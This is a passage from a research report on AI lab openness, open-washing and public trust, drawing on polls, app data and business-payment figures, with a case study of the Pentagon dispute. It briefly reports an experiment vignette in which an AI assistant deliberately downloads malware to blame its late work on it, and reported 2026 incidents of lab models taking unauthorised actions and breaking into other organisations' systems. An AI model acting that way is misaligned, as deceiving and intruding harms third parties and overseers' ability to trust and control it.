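Publishing training data can expose a lab to lawsuits, because authors can search the data for their books and use what they find as evidence in court. Zingg and colleagues report that legal uncertainty has already led developers to publish less training data. Such claims are harder to prove against a lab that hides its data, so transparency can put a lab at a legal disadvantage. This may help explain why even open-weight labs disclose so little about their data, though IBM earned every available point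 for data disclosure.

### Open-washing

Critics accuse a company of open-washing when it calls a model open but withholds most of what went into it. According to the research that Zingg and colleagues reviewed, developers often exaggerate how transparent their models are, and most models they present as transparent have only open weights.

A company that calls its model open source may win goodwill from programmers and qualify for the EU AI Act's exemptions for such models. Zingg and colleagues warn that these exemptions could mean less scrutiny.

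The charge is harder to judge when a lab publishes most of its data. Nvidia withholds some of the data behind its Nemotron 3 models because it has no right to redistribute it. Zingg and colleagues still class these models as fully transparent because their definition requires labs to publish only a large share of the data, but a stricter definition would exclude them. Other AI models wrote much of Nemotron's later training data, and those models may be closed. Other labs publish a list of web addresses instead of the data, and the pages can change or vanish.

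Meta's description of Llama as "open source" is a clearer case of open-washing, because Meta withheld the training data and Llama's licence restricted some companies. "Open-weight" would have been accurate. A lab that calls its model open-weight and lists what it has withheld isn't open-washing, however little it publishes.

### Does an "open" label make people trust a model more?

*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* argues that open source improves public trust by creating transparency. It cites a survey in which 61% of people were ambivalent about AI or unwilling to trust it. The survey shows that trust is low, but not that openness would raise it. The paper also acknowledges that AI research is too technical for most citizens to follow.

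No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling people an AI model is open makes them trust it more, though several have tested other kinds of information.

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) presented people with one of two government decisions involving an algorithm, a refused visa or a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the algorithm's decision raised trust more than making the algorithm accessible, though the effects varied between the two cases. Fang and colleagues repeated the study in 2025 and again found that explanations raised trust, but accessibility mattered too, according to FORRT's database of repeated studies.

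Publishing weights resembles making an algorithm accessible, because outsiders can inspect the model but get no explanation of a particular answer. If Grimmelikhuijsen's result applies to AI labs, a lab would gain more public trust by explaining its model's answers than by publishing its weights. The newer study makes that less certain, and both studies concern governments, which people can't switch as easily as they can switch AI labs.

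*In AI We Trust?* (2019) asked people to rate imagined decisions by humans and AI systems. They rated a model as much more trustworthy when they were told how it was trained and tested. One participant found it "disconcerting that the data used to train the AI is not available". This suggests that openness about training data, which most open-weight labs withhold, could matter to the public.

Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how patients responded to labels for medical AI devices. Information about performance, official approval, oversight by doctors and other providers, and the device's added value increased trust and willingness to use the device, with odds ratios between 1.47 and 1.73. For a patient with a 50% chance of trusting the device, that would raise the chance to between about 60% and 63%. Information about data privacy and safety procedures had less influence.

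According to the AEA RCT Registry (2025), where economists describe experiments in advance, an experiment planned for early 2026 would ask about 5,000 American adults to choose between imaginary AI assistants. The assistants would differ in provider, performance, usage limits and monthly price. They would not differ in whether their weights were public, so the experiment could not estimate how much people would pay per month for openness.

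## Which AI companies does the public trust, and why?

Researchers have rarely tested how openness affects trust, but pollsters have often asked Americans whom they trust on AI. Anthropic (2026) commissioned one of the largest such surveys, in which YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. In that survey, 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Every other institution scored higher, including the federal government at 20% and independent experts at 43%.

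Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate a result that reflects badly on its own industry. But it wants laws that require independent safety tests of the most capable models, and public distrust of AI companies strengthens the case for such laws. The company mentioned this proposal when it published the survey.

### Low trust in the whole industry

Trust in businesses' use of AI rose slowly until 2026, when it fell. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, found that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20%. The question covers any business that uses AI, such as a bank that screens loan applications, so the answers may have little to do with AI labs.

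The Pew Research Center asked about people instead of companies. In November 2026, 33% of American adults had confidence in the leaders of technology companies to act in the public's interest, the lowest share for any group in the survey (Ludwig, 2026, *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*). The figures of 15%, 27% and 33% don't form a trend because they come from different questions, and deciding the future of AI is a much larger power than using it responsibly in a business.

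British opinion is also negative. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons do not like the big AI companies. However, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* shows that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

Many people use AI without liking the companies that make it. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that in July 2026, 65% of people in closely contested American congressional districts viewed AI companies unfavourably and 23% favourably. In the group's national survey in December 2025, 77% of Americans said they used AI. Navigator Research also publishes advice on political messages, and it words some questions strongly, such as one asking whether AI chief executives are "part of a corrupt elite". A simple favourability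 rating is less likely to push people towards an answer.

*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), from the polling company Morning Consult, found that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. But average net trust in ten AI brands, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it, fell from a peak of about 12 points in October 2025 to 8.5 by April 2026.

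### Anthropic 15th, OpenAI 68th

Americans distinguish between AI companies. Axios reported that Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th in the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of corporate reputations.

The Harris Poll chose the companies in December 2025 by asking 6,226 Americans which two companies had the best reputations and which two had the worst. The 100 companies with the most mentions, good or bad, went into the ranking. A second group of 18,523 people then each rated two companies on six dimensions of reputation, which the pollster combined into a single score. Each company's score is based on ratings from 325 people, all of whom said they were at least somewhat familiar with it.

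Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview can't explain its high rank, because the ratings date from 13 February to 3 March 2026 and the company announced the model on 7 April. The rating period did overlap with Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude.

Ranks also don't show how far apart the scores are, so when many companies have similar scores, a small difference can separate two of them by dozens of places. The Harris Poll sells reputation tracking to companies, so it benefits when they worry about their reputations, whichever company ranks first.

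The two labs look much more alike in Morning Consult's results. Morning Consult asked American adults whether they trusted each brand to do the right thing, including adults who didn't know the brand. The first three columns of figures come from its surveys in March and April 2026, and the last two are calculated from those figures.

| Brand | Trust a lot or some | Trust not much or not at all | Don't know or no opinion | Net trust | Trusting share of people with an opinion |
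|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | +23 | 72% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | +21 | 70% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | +9 | 58% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | +8 | 56% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +8 | 65% |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 16% | 68% | 0 | 50% |

Anthropic and OpenAI had almost the same net trust because nearly three-quarters of adults had no opinion of Anthropic. Among people with an opinion, Anthropic did better than OpenAI but worse than Google's and Microsoft's products. The Harris Poll left out people who didn't know a company, which probably explains part of the difference between the two surveys. A little-known company can have an excellent reputation among people who know it but little trust from the public as a whole.

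People may also judge a product and its maker differently. Laughlin reports that ChatGPT has a net trust of 18 points among Americans, about twice OpenAI's. Some may like the chatbot but dislike the company, while others may not know that OpenAI makes it.

A poll of young adults contradicts the Harris ranking. TechSpot reported that CNBC and Generation Lab asked Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei got 24%, behind Sam Altman of OpenAI at 31% and Satya Nadella of Microsoft at 35%. At least 65% of respondents distrusted each leader, so the poll apparently offered no "don't know" option, and people who had never heard of Amodei may have said they didn't trust him. The poll also came after the summer's incidents with runaway AI agents, while the Harris ratings came before them.

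### What lies behind the distrust

Few people credit AI companies with good motives. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, Morning Consult showed 1,048 adults a list of statements about American AI companies. Only 13% agreed that the companies sincerely wanted to limit the harm their products might do, and 12% that their leaders were generally credible and trustworthy, while 31% agreed that the companies put profit before the public good. More people agreed with practical praise than with praise of the companies' motives or leaders. For example, 31% agreed that the companies make information easier to find. In the terms Mayer and colleagues used, the public doubts the companies' benevolence and integrity more than their ability.

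People are just as doubtful when companies ask for regulation. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 43% of 1,690 adults thought AI companies proposed rules mainly to help themselves and block competition, while 9% thought they mainly wanted to protect the public. Another 15% thought both motives were equally important, and 33% weren't sure. Someone who suspects a lab of using regulation to block competition could easily suspect it of withholding a model for the same reason.

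Trust also varies with politics and income. According to Axios, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's partisan gap was 1 point. Morning Consult found that people earning over $100,000 trusted AI companies to use AI responsibly by a net 11 points, while those earning under $50,000 distrusted them by a net 22. Release decisions can't easily explain such gaps, since rich and poor Americans see the same decisions.

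### Do people trust Claude because they use it?

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of AI assistants. In June 2026, Zou surveyed 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month, recruited through Prolific, an online research panel. Zou weighted the answers to match the ages and education of American AI users, so the results don't describe adults who avoid AI. Zou works for Profound, a marketing company that helps brands appear in AI assistants' answers. Profound benefits if businesses take these assistants seriously, but has no obvious stake in which one people trust most.

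Respondents ranked the companies' products by how much they trusted the provider. For each pair of products, Zou counted how many people ranked each one higher.

| Comparison | People who ranked both | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and ChatGPT | 592 | Claude higher, 59% to 41% |
| Claude and Gemini | 535 | Claude higher, 66% to 34% |
| ChatGPT and Gemini | 1,081 | ChatGPT higher, 60% to 40% |
| ChatGPT and Copilot | 556 | ChatGPT higher, 61% to 39% |
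| Gemini and Copilot | 574 | Gemini higher, 57% to 43% |

Claude's lead over ChatGPT is too large to be sampling error, because the margin of error for 592 people is about 4 points. It is less clear who those people represent. Zou describes them in the abstract as users of both products, but the method required only that they had ranked both.

The respondents who used these products and those who ranked them are different groups. In the past month, 85.7% of respondents had used ChatGPT and 77.4% had used Gemini, so at least 63%, or about 1,260 people, had used both, but only 1,081 ranked both. The 592 people who compared Claude with ChatGPT may therefore include some who don't use Claude, so the result doesn't show what people think after trying both products.

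Claude comes out ahead of ChatGPT among respondents who ranked both, but that comparison also leaves out anyone who ranked ChatGPT without ranking Claude. Zou's other figures imply that about 74% of respondents put ChatGPT among their three most trusted products, while about 44% put Claude there.

Opinions of Claude also differ sharply between users and non-users. Among its users, 76% put it in their top three, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but didn't use it. That 35-point gap was the largest for any product. ChatGPT's gap was 24 points, and 54% of people who had heard of it but didn't use it put it in their top three.

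Zou's abstract concludes that people come to trust a product "through use rather than reputation". The survey can't establish this, because each person answered it only once. People who already trusted Anthropic may have been more likely to try Claude.

Zou's whole 35-point gap could exist even if using Claude never changed anyone's mind. Of every 1,000 AI users, 794 had heard of Claude and about 445 put it in their top three. The gap would appear if 58% of the people who trusted Claude decided to use it, compared with 23% of the others who had heard of it. People who tried Claude, disliked it and stopped using it would widen the gap further, because they would count as non-users.

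Zou acknowledges that the survey can't separate the two explanations. Anthropic's survey gives some reason to suspect that trusting people choose AI, since people who used AI daily for both work and personal life trusted every institution more, including governments. Using a chatbot is unlikely to make someone trust the federal government, so these users were probably more trusting to begin with.

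If researchers repeatedly asked the same people about their trust in Anthropic, they could check whether new Claude users had trusted the company before they started. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey that questioned the same 1,241 Americans in early 2026 and again that summer. The survey included no questions about trust in AI companies. In the summer, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 29% of heavy users.

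### Do people want companies to limit their own products?

Most Americans approve of companies limiting how their products are used, even though few trust them to decide how AI develops. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 adults, conducted on 25 February 2026 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies. In the survey, 67% agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government disagrees. When asked to weigh such limits against military needs, 53% said AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% said they should be required to give the military full access.

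Technology companies benefit from a finding that the public wants them to set their own rules. The survey's examples may also have increased support for such rules, because 54% of respondents already thought AI-powered mass surveillance was too dangerous. A person can approve of a company refusing to help with surveillance but object when it refuses to help with biology homework. The survey covered limits on a product's use, but not whether a company should withhold a model altogether.

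When asked whom they trust most with decisions about AI, 14% of ITIF's respondents chose AI companies, the same share as chose the military. Only an independent scientific or ethics board ranked higher, at 22%. In Anthropic's survey, almost the same percentage chose AI companies, but that put them last. Where AI companies rank depends partly on which alternatives a survey offers and how many a person can choose, but independent experts came first in both surveys.

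The AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger regulation of AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, two months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), mentions that decision as background but does not report whether people approved of it. In the closest question, which was about building AI rather than releasing it, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it.

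Voters in the same survey preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The institute also found that support for banning local data centres was 57% when the alternative was a data centre without AI rules, but 38% when the alternative was one with safeguards. Support for withholding a model might depend just as much on whether the alternative is a release with strong safeguards.

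In a Reuters/Ipsos poll covered by International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026), nearly three in four Americans said technology firms are not doing enough to prevent harm from AI, and more than half said slowing its development would be good. But people who want slower development may still doubt a lab's reasons for withholding a particular model.

Verasight came closest to asking whether people believe what a lab says about safety. On 18 and 19 June, a week after the government restricted exports of Claude Fable 5, Verasight asked whom people trusted more to determine whether "the model" was safe. Thirty percent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation. Verasight did not offer independent testers as a choice, though 89% of respondents supported having outside evaluators review the most powerful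 systems before release.

### How many people can a release decision reach?

A lab's decision to open or withhold a model can't directly change trust among people who have never heard of the lab. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 2,187 registered voters. At least 92% had heard of Meta, 74% of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 42% of DeepSeek. The survey included an invented company, Moros, to catch careless answers, and only 1.8% claimed to have heard of it.

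Awareness of Anthropic was 20 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and 26 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with no more than a high school education. The one-point partisan gap in the Harris ranking therefore compares Democrats who know Anthropic with the smaller share of Republicans who do, and may not predict what other Republicans would think of it.

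More people have heard of a lab than use its products or follow its decisions. In Verasight's June survey, 51% of respondents had heard of Claude. Of those who had heard of at least one AI tool, 9% had used Claude in the past month and 45% had used ChatGPT. In February, ITIF found that only 12% of adults had heard "a lot" about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, despite national news coverage.

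If a decision to withhold a model reached a similar 12% of adults and raised trust in the lab by 10 points among them, trust among all adults would rise by 1.2 points, assuming nobody else's trust changed. ITIF's survey had a margin of error of 2 points, so a survey of that size would probably miss the change. To detect it, pollsters would need a much larger sample or a study of the people who had heard the news. A small national effect could still matter to a lab if those people included its largest customers.

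### Does openness explain any of these differences?

None of these surveys isolates the effect of openness on trust. They compare companies that differ in many ways, and none includes a question about whether respondents know which companies publish weights.

The comparisons don't suggest that openness brings much trust from the general public. Of the six brands in the table of Morning Consult's results, Meta AI and DeepSeek are trusted by the smallest shares of people who have an opinion of them, although both companies were known for publishing weights. Between April 2025 and April 2026, net trust fell by 5 points for Meta AI and 1.5 for DeepSeek, while it rose by 6 for Gemini, whose weights Google doesn't publish. But many people know Meta mainly from Facebook, and some may distrust DeepSeek because it is Chinese. Either company might have scored even lower with closed models.

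Net trust in ChatGPT ranges from 80 points in Nigeria to 3 in Canada. OpenAI withholds the weights of its flagship models in both countries, so its release policy alone can't explain the difference.

In an experiment in Zou's survey, respondents chose between imaginary AI plans. Zou varied the plans' prices and data policies at random to work out how much respondents valued each policy. They would pay about $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, but only $2.97 to keep the conversations out of a model's training data. The experiment could also have tested openness, but Zou did not vary whether the model's weights were public or whether the company had withheld a more powerful model.

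## When one lab's reputation falls, do its rivals gain?

After a scandal at one company, customers may switch to a competitor that they think behaves better, or they may decide that the whole industry is just as bad and trust every company in it less. Marketing researchers call both effects spillovers. If the first effect is stronger among AI labs, a lab has a commercial reason to behave better than its competitors, but if the second is stronger, even a careful lab loses trust because of other labs' mistakes.

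A rival can gain customers from another lab's scandal even as trust in the whole industry falls. Suppose 1,000 customers leave a lab after a scandal, of whom 600 join a rival and 400 give up on AI. The rival also loses 200 of its own customers, who give up on AI because they no longer trust any lab. The rival ends up with 400 more customers, although the industry as a whole has lost 600.

### Evidence from car recalls

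Roehm and Tybout (2006), in *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?*, used three experiments to identify when one brand's scandal damages beliefs about competing brands and about that type of product. Because this happened only under certain conditions, their work gives no reason to expect every scandal at an AI lab to hurt its rivals.

In *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media*, Borah and Tellis (2016) followed online comments about 48 car models from Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Chrysler during a series of recalls. After one maker recalled a car, people also complained more about similar cars from other makers. The effect was strongest between brands from the same country, and a leading brand's recall did more damage to a smaller brand than the reverse.

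Chrysler, the only American brand of the four, benefited from a Toyota recall. Complaints about its cars fell and its sales rose, at least for a while, according to the University of Washington (2015), where Borah taught. The damage to the Japanese rivals was small. On average, online comments about a rival's recall took $7.3 million off a company's stock market value over six days, which is little for a large carmaker.

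Giannetti and Srinivasan (2021), in *The cloud and its silver lining*, found almost the opposite for companies from the same country. They examined US sales of 124 cars between 2006 and 2015. A recall hurt sales of other models of the same brand, but cars from other companies from the same country sold better. This may be because a recall makes people speak worse of similar cars, but buyers who need a car anyway still choose one of them.

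The two studies lead to different predictions for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American and sell similar chatbots. Borah and Tellis' results suggest that a scandal at OpenAI would hurt Anthropic, especially because OpenAI is better known, and might help a Chinese lab such as DeepSeek. Giannetti and Srinivasan's results suggest that Anthropic would gain.

### Do people judge all AIs by one?

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) directly tested whether one system's behavior affects how people judge other AI systems. In their first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant followed the normal procedure for installing software. In the other, it deliberately downloaded malicious software so it could blame the damage for its late work, and its colleagues got into trouble. Participants then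 rated how likely such assistants in general were to act immorally.

In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal. This time participants rated AIs and humans in general. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, where a higher number means people expected worse behaviour.

| Group that participants rated | After a neutral act by one member | After a harmful act by one member |
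|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

One bad chatbot lowered people's opinion of chatbots, and one bad human assistant similarly lowered their opinion of human assistants. But when people judged "AIs" or "humans" in general, only their opinion of AIs fell. Manoli and colleagues suggest that this is because people see AIs as much alike but know from experience how much humans differ. Participants who had read about the harmful AI still expected AIs in general to behave better than humans.

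The experiments measured opinions of AI systems immediately after a short invented story. Participants weren't told which company had made the assistant and didn't choose between products. Someone who thinks worse of all AIs may still prefer one lab to another, especially if the two labs have publicly taken different sides.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic appeared to gain when OpenAI's reputation fell in February 2026. Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon, the American defence department, but refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or for lethal weapons that operate without human control. On 27 February, Anthropic lost the contract and the Pentagon blacklisted it. OpenAI announced its own deal hours later, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*.

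Many users saw OpenAI as having taken advantage of Anthropic's principled stand, even though the Pentagon had agreed to limits for OpenAI similar to those Anthropic had wanted. A Reddit post urging people to cancel and delete ChatGPT received 30,000 upvotes. Some protesters also objected to a $25 million donation that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had made to a group supporting President Trump. Sam Altman later called the Pentagon deal "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026).

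The dispute was about limits on how customers may use a model, not about openness, since both labs kept the weights of their best models closed throughout. It can help show whether customers act on a lab's reputation, but not whether they reward a lab for publishing its models.

#### What does a 295% rise mean?

Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app 295% more often on Saturday 28 February than on the day before, according to an estimate from the app-data company Sensor Tower that Lee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775% the same day. Claude's American downloads rose by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, doubling in two days, and Claude reached first place in Apple's US app store.

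A percentage rise can sound enormous when the starting number is small. Sensor Tower's report did not include the number of people who uninstalled ChatGPT, but if, for example, 2 in every 1,000 users normally do so each day, a 295% rise would bring that to 7.9. The extra loss would be 5.9 users in 1,000, or about 0.6%.

The protest lasted longer than a day. From 28 February to 3 March, uninstalls averaged 200% above their level in the previous 30 days. On the same assumption, 6 users in 1,000 deleted the app each day instead of 2, so the extra uninstalls over the four days came to 1.6% of users. Deleting the app doesn't close an account, so some of these people may have kept using ChatGPT's website or reinstalled the app later.

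A small loss of users for OpenAI could be a large gain for Anthropic. Lee put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. If 0.6% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by about a third.

On the Saturday, ChatGPT had 13% fewer daily users in the United States than the day before, but only 2% fewer than in the previous week. The day-to-day figure exaggerates the protest if people normally use ChatGPT less at weekends. Claude had also started rising in the app store before then. It ranked 124th on 28 January and had climbed roughly 100 places by 22 February, though the last 20 or so places are the hardest to gain.

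### Did the effect last?

The app-data company Apptopia estimates how daily use in the United States is split among the seven largest chatbot apps. The figures below come from its monthly *Gen AI Chatbots* briefs (Apptopia, 2026).

| Month | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 57% | about 13% | not given |
| January 2026 | 45.3% | about 25% | 1.5% |
| February 2026 | 42% | about 25% | about 4% |
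| March 2026 | 38.7% | about 25% | 10% |
| April 2026 | 38.1% | about 25% | 13.1% |

Claude's share more than doubled in March, a rise that Apptopia's head of research, Tom Grant, called "a step function, not a trend line". The share kept growing in April, so the gain did not come only from angry users downloading the app over one weekend.

ChatGPT's figures look quite different. Its share fell by an average of 2.5 percentage points a month between August and February, mostly while Gemini was growing, and by about 2 points a month in the two months after the Pentagon deal. The protest did not speed up the decline, though it may have kept it from slowing.

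Claude gained about 9 points between February and April, while ChatGPT lost about 4. The rest of Claude's gain must have come from smaller apps, or from people who started using Claude without giving up ChatGPT.

Detecting a loss of trust in the whole industry requires the total number of users, because market shares always add up to 100%. Apptopia found that chatbot apps had 3.8% more daily users in April than in February, so Americans did not respond to the dispute by abandoning chatbots.

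Other measures also rose for Claude, but less clearly. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults which AI services they had used in the past week. Claude's share was 3.0% in early March, 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April. Each survey found only 50 to 90 Claude users, and none took place before the dispute to provide a baseline. The analytics company Statcounter counts visits that chatbots send to other websites. TechRadar (2026) reported that Claude's share of these visits more than doubled in March, then slipped from 2.91% to 2.66% in April.

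ChatGPT uninstalls were also still higher than a year earlier, up 413% in March and 132% in April, according to Sensor Tower figures that Shopifreaks relayed. Some of that increase would have happened anyway if ChatGPT had more users than the year before.

OpenAI kept growing worldwide. It reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February, according to The American Bazaar, and had close to 1 billion by the middle of the year. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) says the company had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025. The Pentagon deal can't have caused the missed target, because OpenAI signed it two months after the deadline.

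The protest therefore visibly helped Claude but did ChatGPT little lasting damage. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* similarly called the boycott "a rounding error in OpenAI's business" but a milestone for Anthropic, because people outside AI circles now knew of Claude. Some of Claude's new users may have come because of the publicity, whatever they thought of OpenAI.

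### What businesses paid for

Businesses are a harder test of whether rivals gain than app users are, because changing supplier takes them time and money. The best monthly record is the Ramp AI Index. Ramp sells corporate cards and expense software, and its index measures the share of its American business customers that pay each lab each month, by card or invoice. The sample covered more than 85,000 businesses by autumn 2026, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026).

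The January figures come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), and the latest come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), which Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, published in November. Figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the changes Ramp reported the following month.

| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% |
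| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| February | 24.4% | 34% to 35%* |
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| May | 41.0%* | 39.6%* |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| July | 43.5%* | 39.7%* |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| September | 43.7%* | 40.6%* |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April. Both labs then appear to have gained about 7 points in May, although OpenAI lost customers in April. A change in Ramp's sample or method is a more likely cause than a sudden rush of buyers, but Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, which gave the June figures, did not mention such a change. The figures up to April and from May onwards are best treated as two separate series.

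Anthropic was already growing quickly before the dispute. It gained 2.1 points in October 2025, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025), and 2.8 points in January. It gained 4.9 points in February, a record at the time, but OpenAI signed its deal at the very end of that month, so the deal explains almost none of that gain.

If Anthropic had kept gaining 4.9 points a month, it would have reached 34.2% in April even without the protest, close to the 34.4% it actually reached. If its growth had instead slowed to January's 2.8 points a month, it would have reached 30%, and the dispute and everything else that happened in March and April would account for the remaining 4.4 points. The dispute could therefore have added anything from almost nothing to a few points on this measure.

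OpenAI's share fell little, if at all, in March, when the protest peaked, then fell 2.9 points in April. Some of the April drop could be a delayed reaction, because a firm that paid its March bill and then cancelled would disappear from the count only in April.

Many businesses buy AI for programming, where Anthropic was strong. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in coding and among large businesses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

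Kharazian doubted that better products were the whole explanation. In Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, the economist judged OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to be roughly as good as Anthropic's Claude Code and cheaper, yet Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. Kharazian suggested that Anthropic may have become "cool", helped by the contrast with OpenAI over the Pentagon. The evidence was thin, consisting of public statements by a singer and a senator that they used Claude. The payments would look the same if engineers preferred Claude Code for its quality.

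The dispute also gave businesses a reason to avoid Anthropic, because the Pentagon had designated the company a security risk, though a judge temporarily blocked the designation. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* reported that Anthropic still gained more than 6 points in March. Any customers it lost through fear of the government were far fewer than those it gained.

Anthropic's share can rise without OpenAI losing a customer, because businesses can pay for both. In January, about 79% of Anthropic's business customers also paid OpenAI, and each lab lost about 4% of its customers a month. Ramp concluded that businesses were adding Anthropic rather than switching to it.

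That had begun to change by May. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported that month that 52% of businesses using either lab used both. If that share applies to April's figures, the customers divided roughly as follows.

| Share of all businesses on Ramp | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid both labs | 16% | 23% |
| Paid only OpenAI | 20% | 10% |
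| Paid only Anthropic | 4% | 12% |

Many OpenAI customers had evidently added Anthropic. The group paying only Anthropic grew because some businesses dropped OpenAI and others chose Anthropic as their first AI supplier. In February, about 70% of first-time buyers who picked either OpenAI or Anthropic chose Anthropic. Ramp's payment records can't show whether any of these businesses had the Pentagon in mind.

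Many firms on Ramp have venture capital backing, so they are not typical American businesses. In March, 80% of the venture-backed firms paid for AI, compared with 45% of firms without institutional investors. Venture-backed firms also preferred Anthropic, by 66% to 59%. Ramp's data may therefore have shown Anthropic in the lead before it was ahead among businesses generally.

Okta, a company that manages employees' logins, found that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business accounts in March 2026 and in monthly users in April, which suggests that Anthropic's lead was not limited to Ramp's data. But Okta's records don't separate the effect of the dispute from that of the coding tools either.

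The Ramp index also counts a firm that pays $20 a month the same as one that pays millions. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's business revenue. If a few of those firms changed supplier over a scandal, a lab could lose a lot of revenue while its share of customers barely changed.

### The incidents of summer and autumn 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had taken unauthorised actions. In several cases, including OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, the models had entered other organisations' computer systems. In the Pentagon dispute, customers could believe that one lab was better than the other, but this time the best-known American labs had similar failures.

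The incidents also resembled the story Manoli and colleagues invented two years earlier, in which an AI assistant harmed people by downloading malicious software. Their results suggest that each disclosure should have lowered opinions of AI systems in general.

Business payments showed no such effect. Anthropic's share on Ramp rose from about 43.5% in July to 44.8% in October, and OpenAI's from about 39.7% to 40.6%. The share of businesses paying for any AI product also rose in October, to 56.8%.

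In August, spending fell by 9.7% among the 1% of firms that spend most on AI. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* attributed this to summer holidays, lower prices and companies steering staff towards cheaper models, and did not mention the incidents. By October, these firms were spending more than before the fall.

New products also make a reputational effect harder to detect. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, the same month as the Hugging Face break-in. Its annualized revenue rose 35% in the quarter to more than $40 billion, according to *Financial Times* figures that Willison relayed. OpenAI might have earned more without the break-in, but nobody can observe what it would have earned.

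SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models and was not one of the four labs, was the fastest-growing supplier in October, when its share rose by 2.2 points to 6.3%. Kharazian credited SpaceXAI's coding product, a popular AI agent and plentiful computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI did not shrink, which suggests that the rise did not come from customers leaving other suppliers over the incidents.

None of this shows that trust survived, because the polls that rank individual labs mostly date from before July, and no published survey appears to have asked the same question about each of the four labs before and after the disclosures. Even if trust in all four fell, that would not prove spillover, since people might have judged each lab by its own incident. To test for spillover, researchers would need to look at a lab that had no incident, or at the days when only one lab had disclosed its failures.

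Payments are an especially poor measure of trust here because customers had few obvious alternatives. A business that wanted to leave OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in would have found that Anthropic, Google and Meta had made similar disclosures.

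## Do software developers choose a model by how open its maker is?

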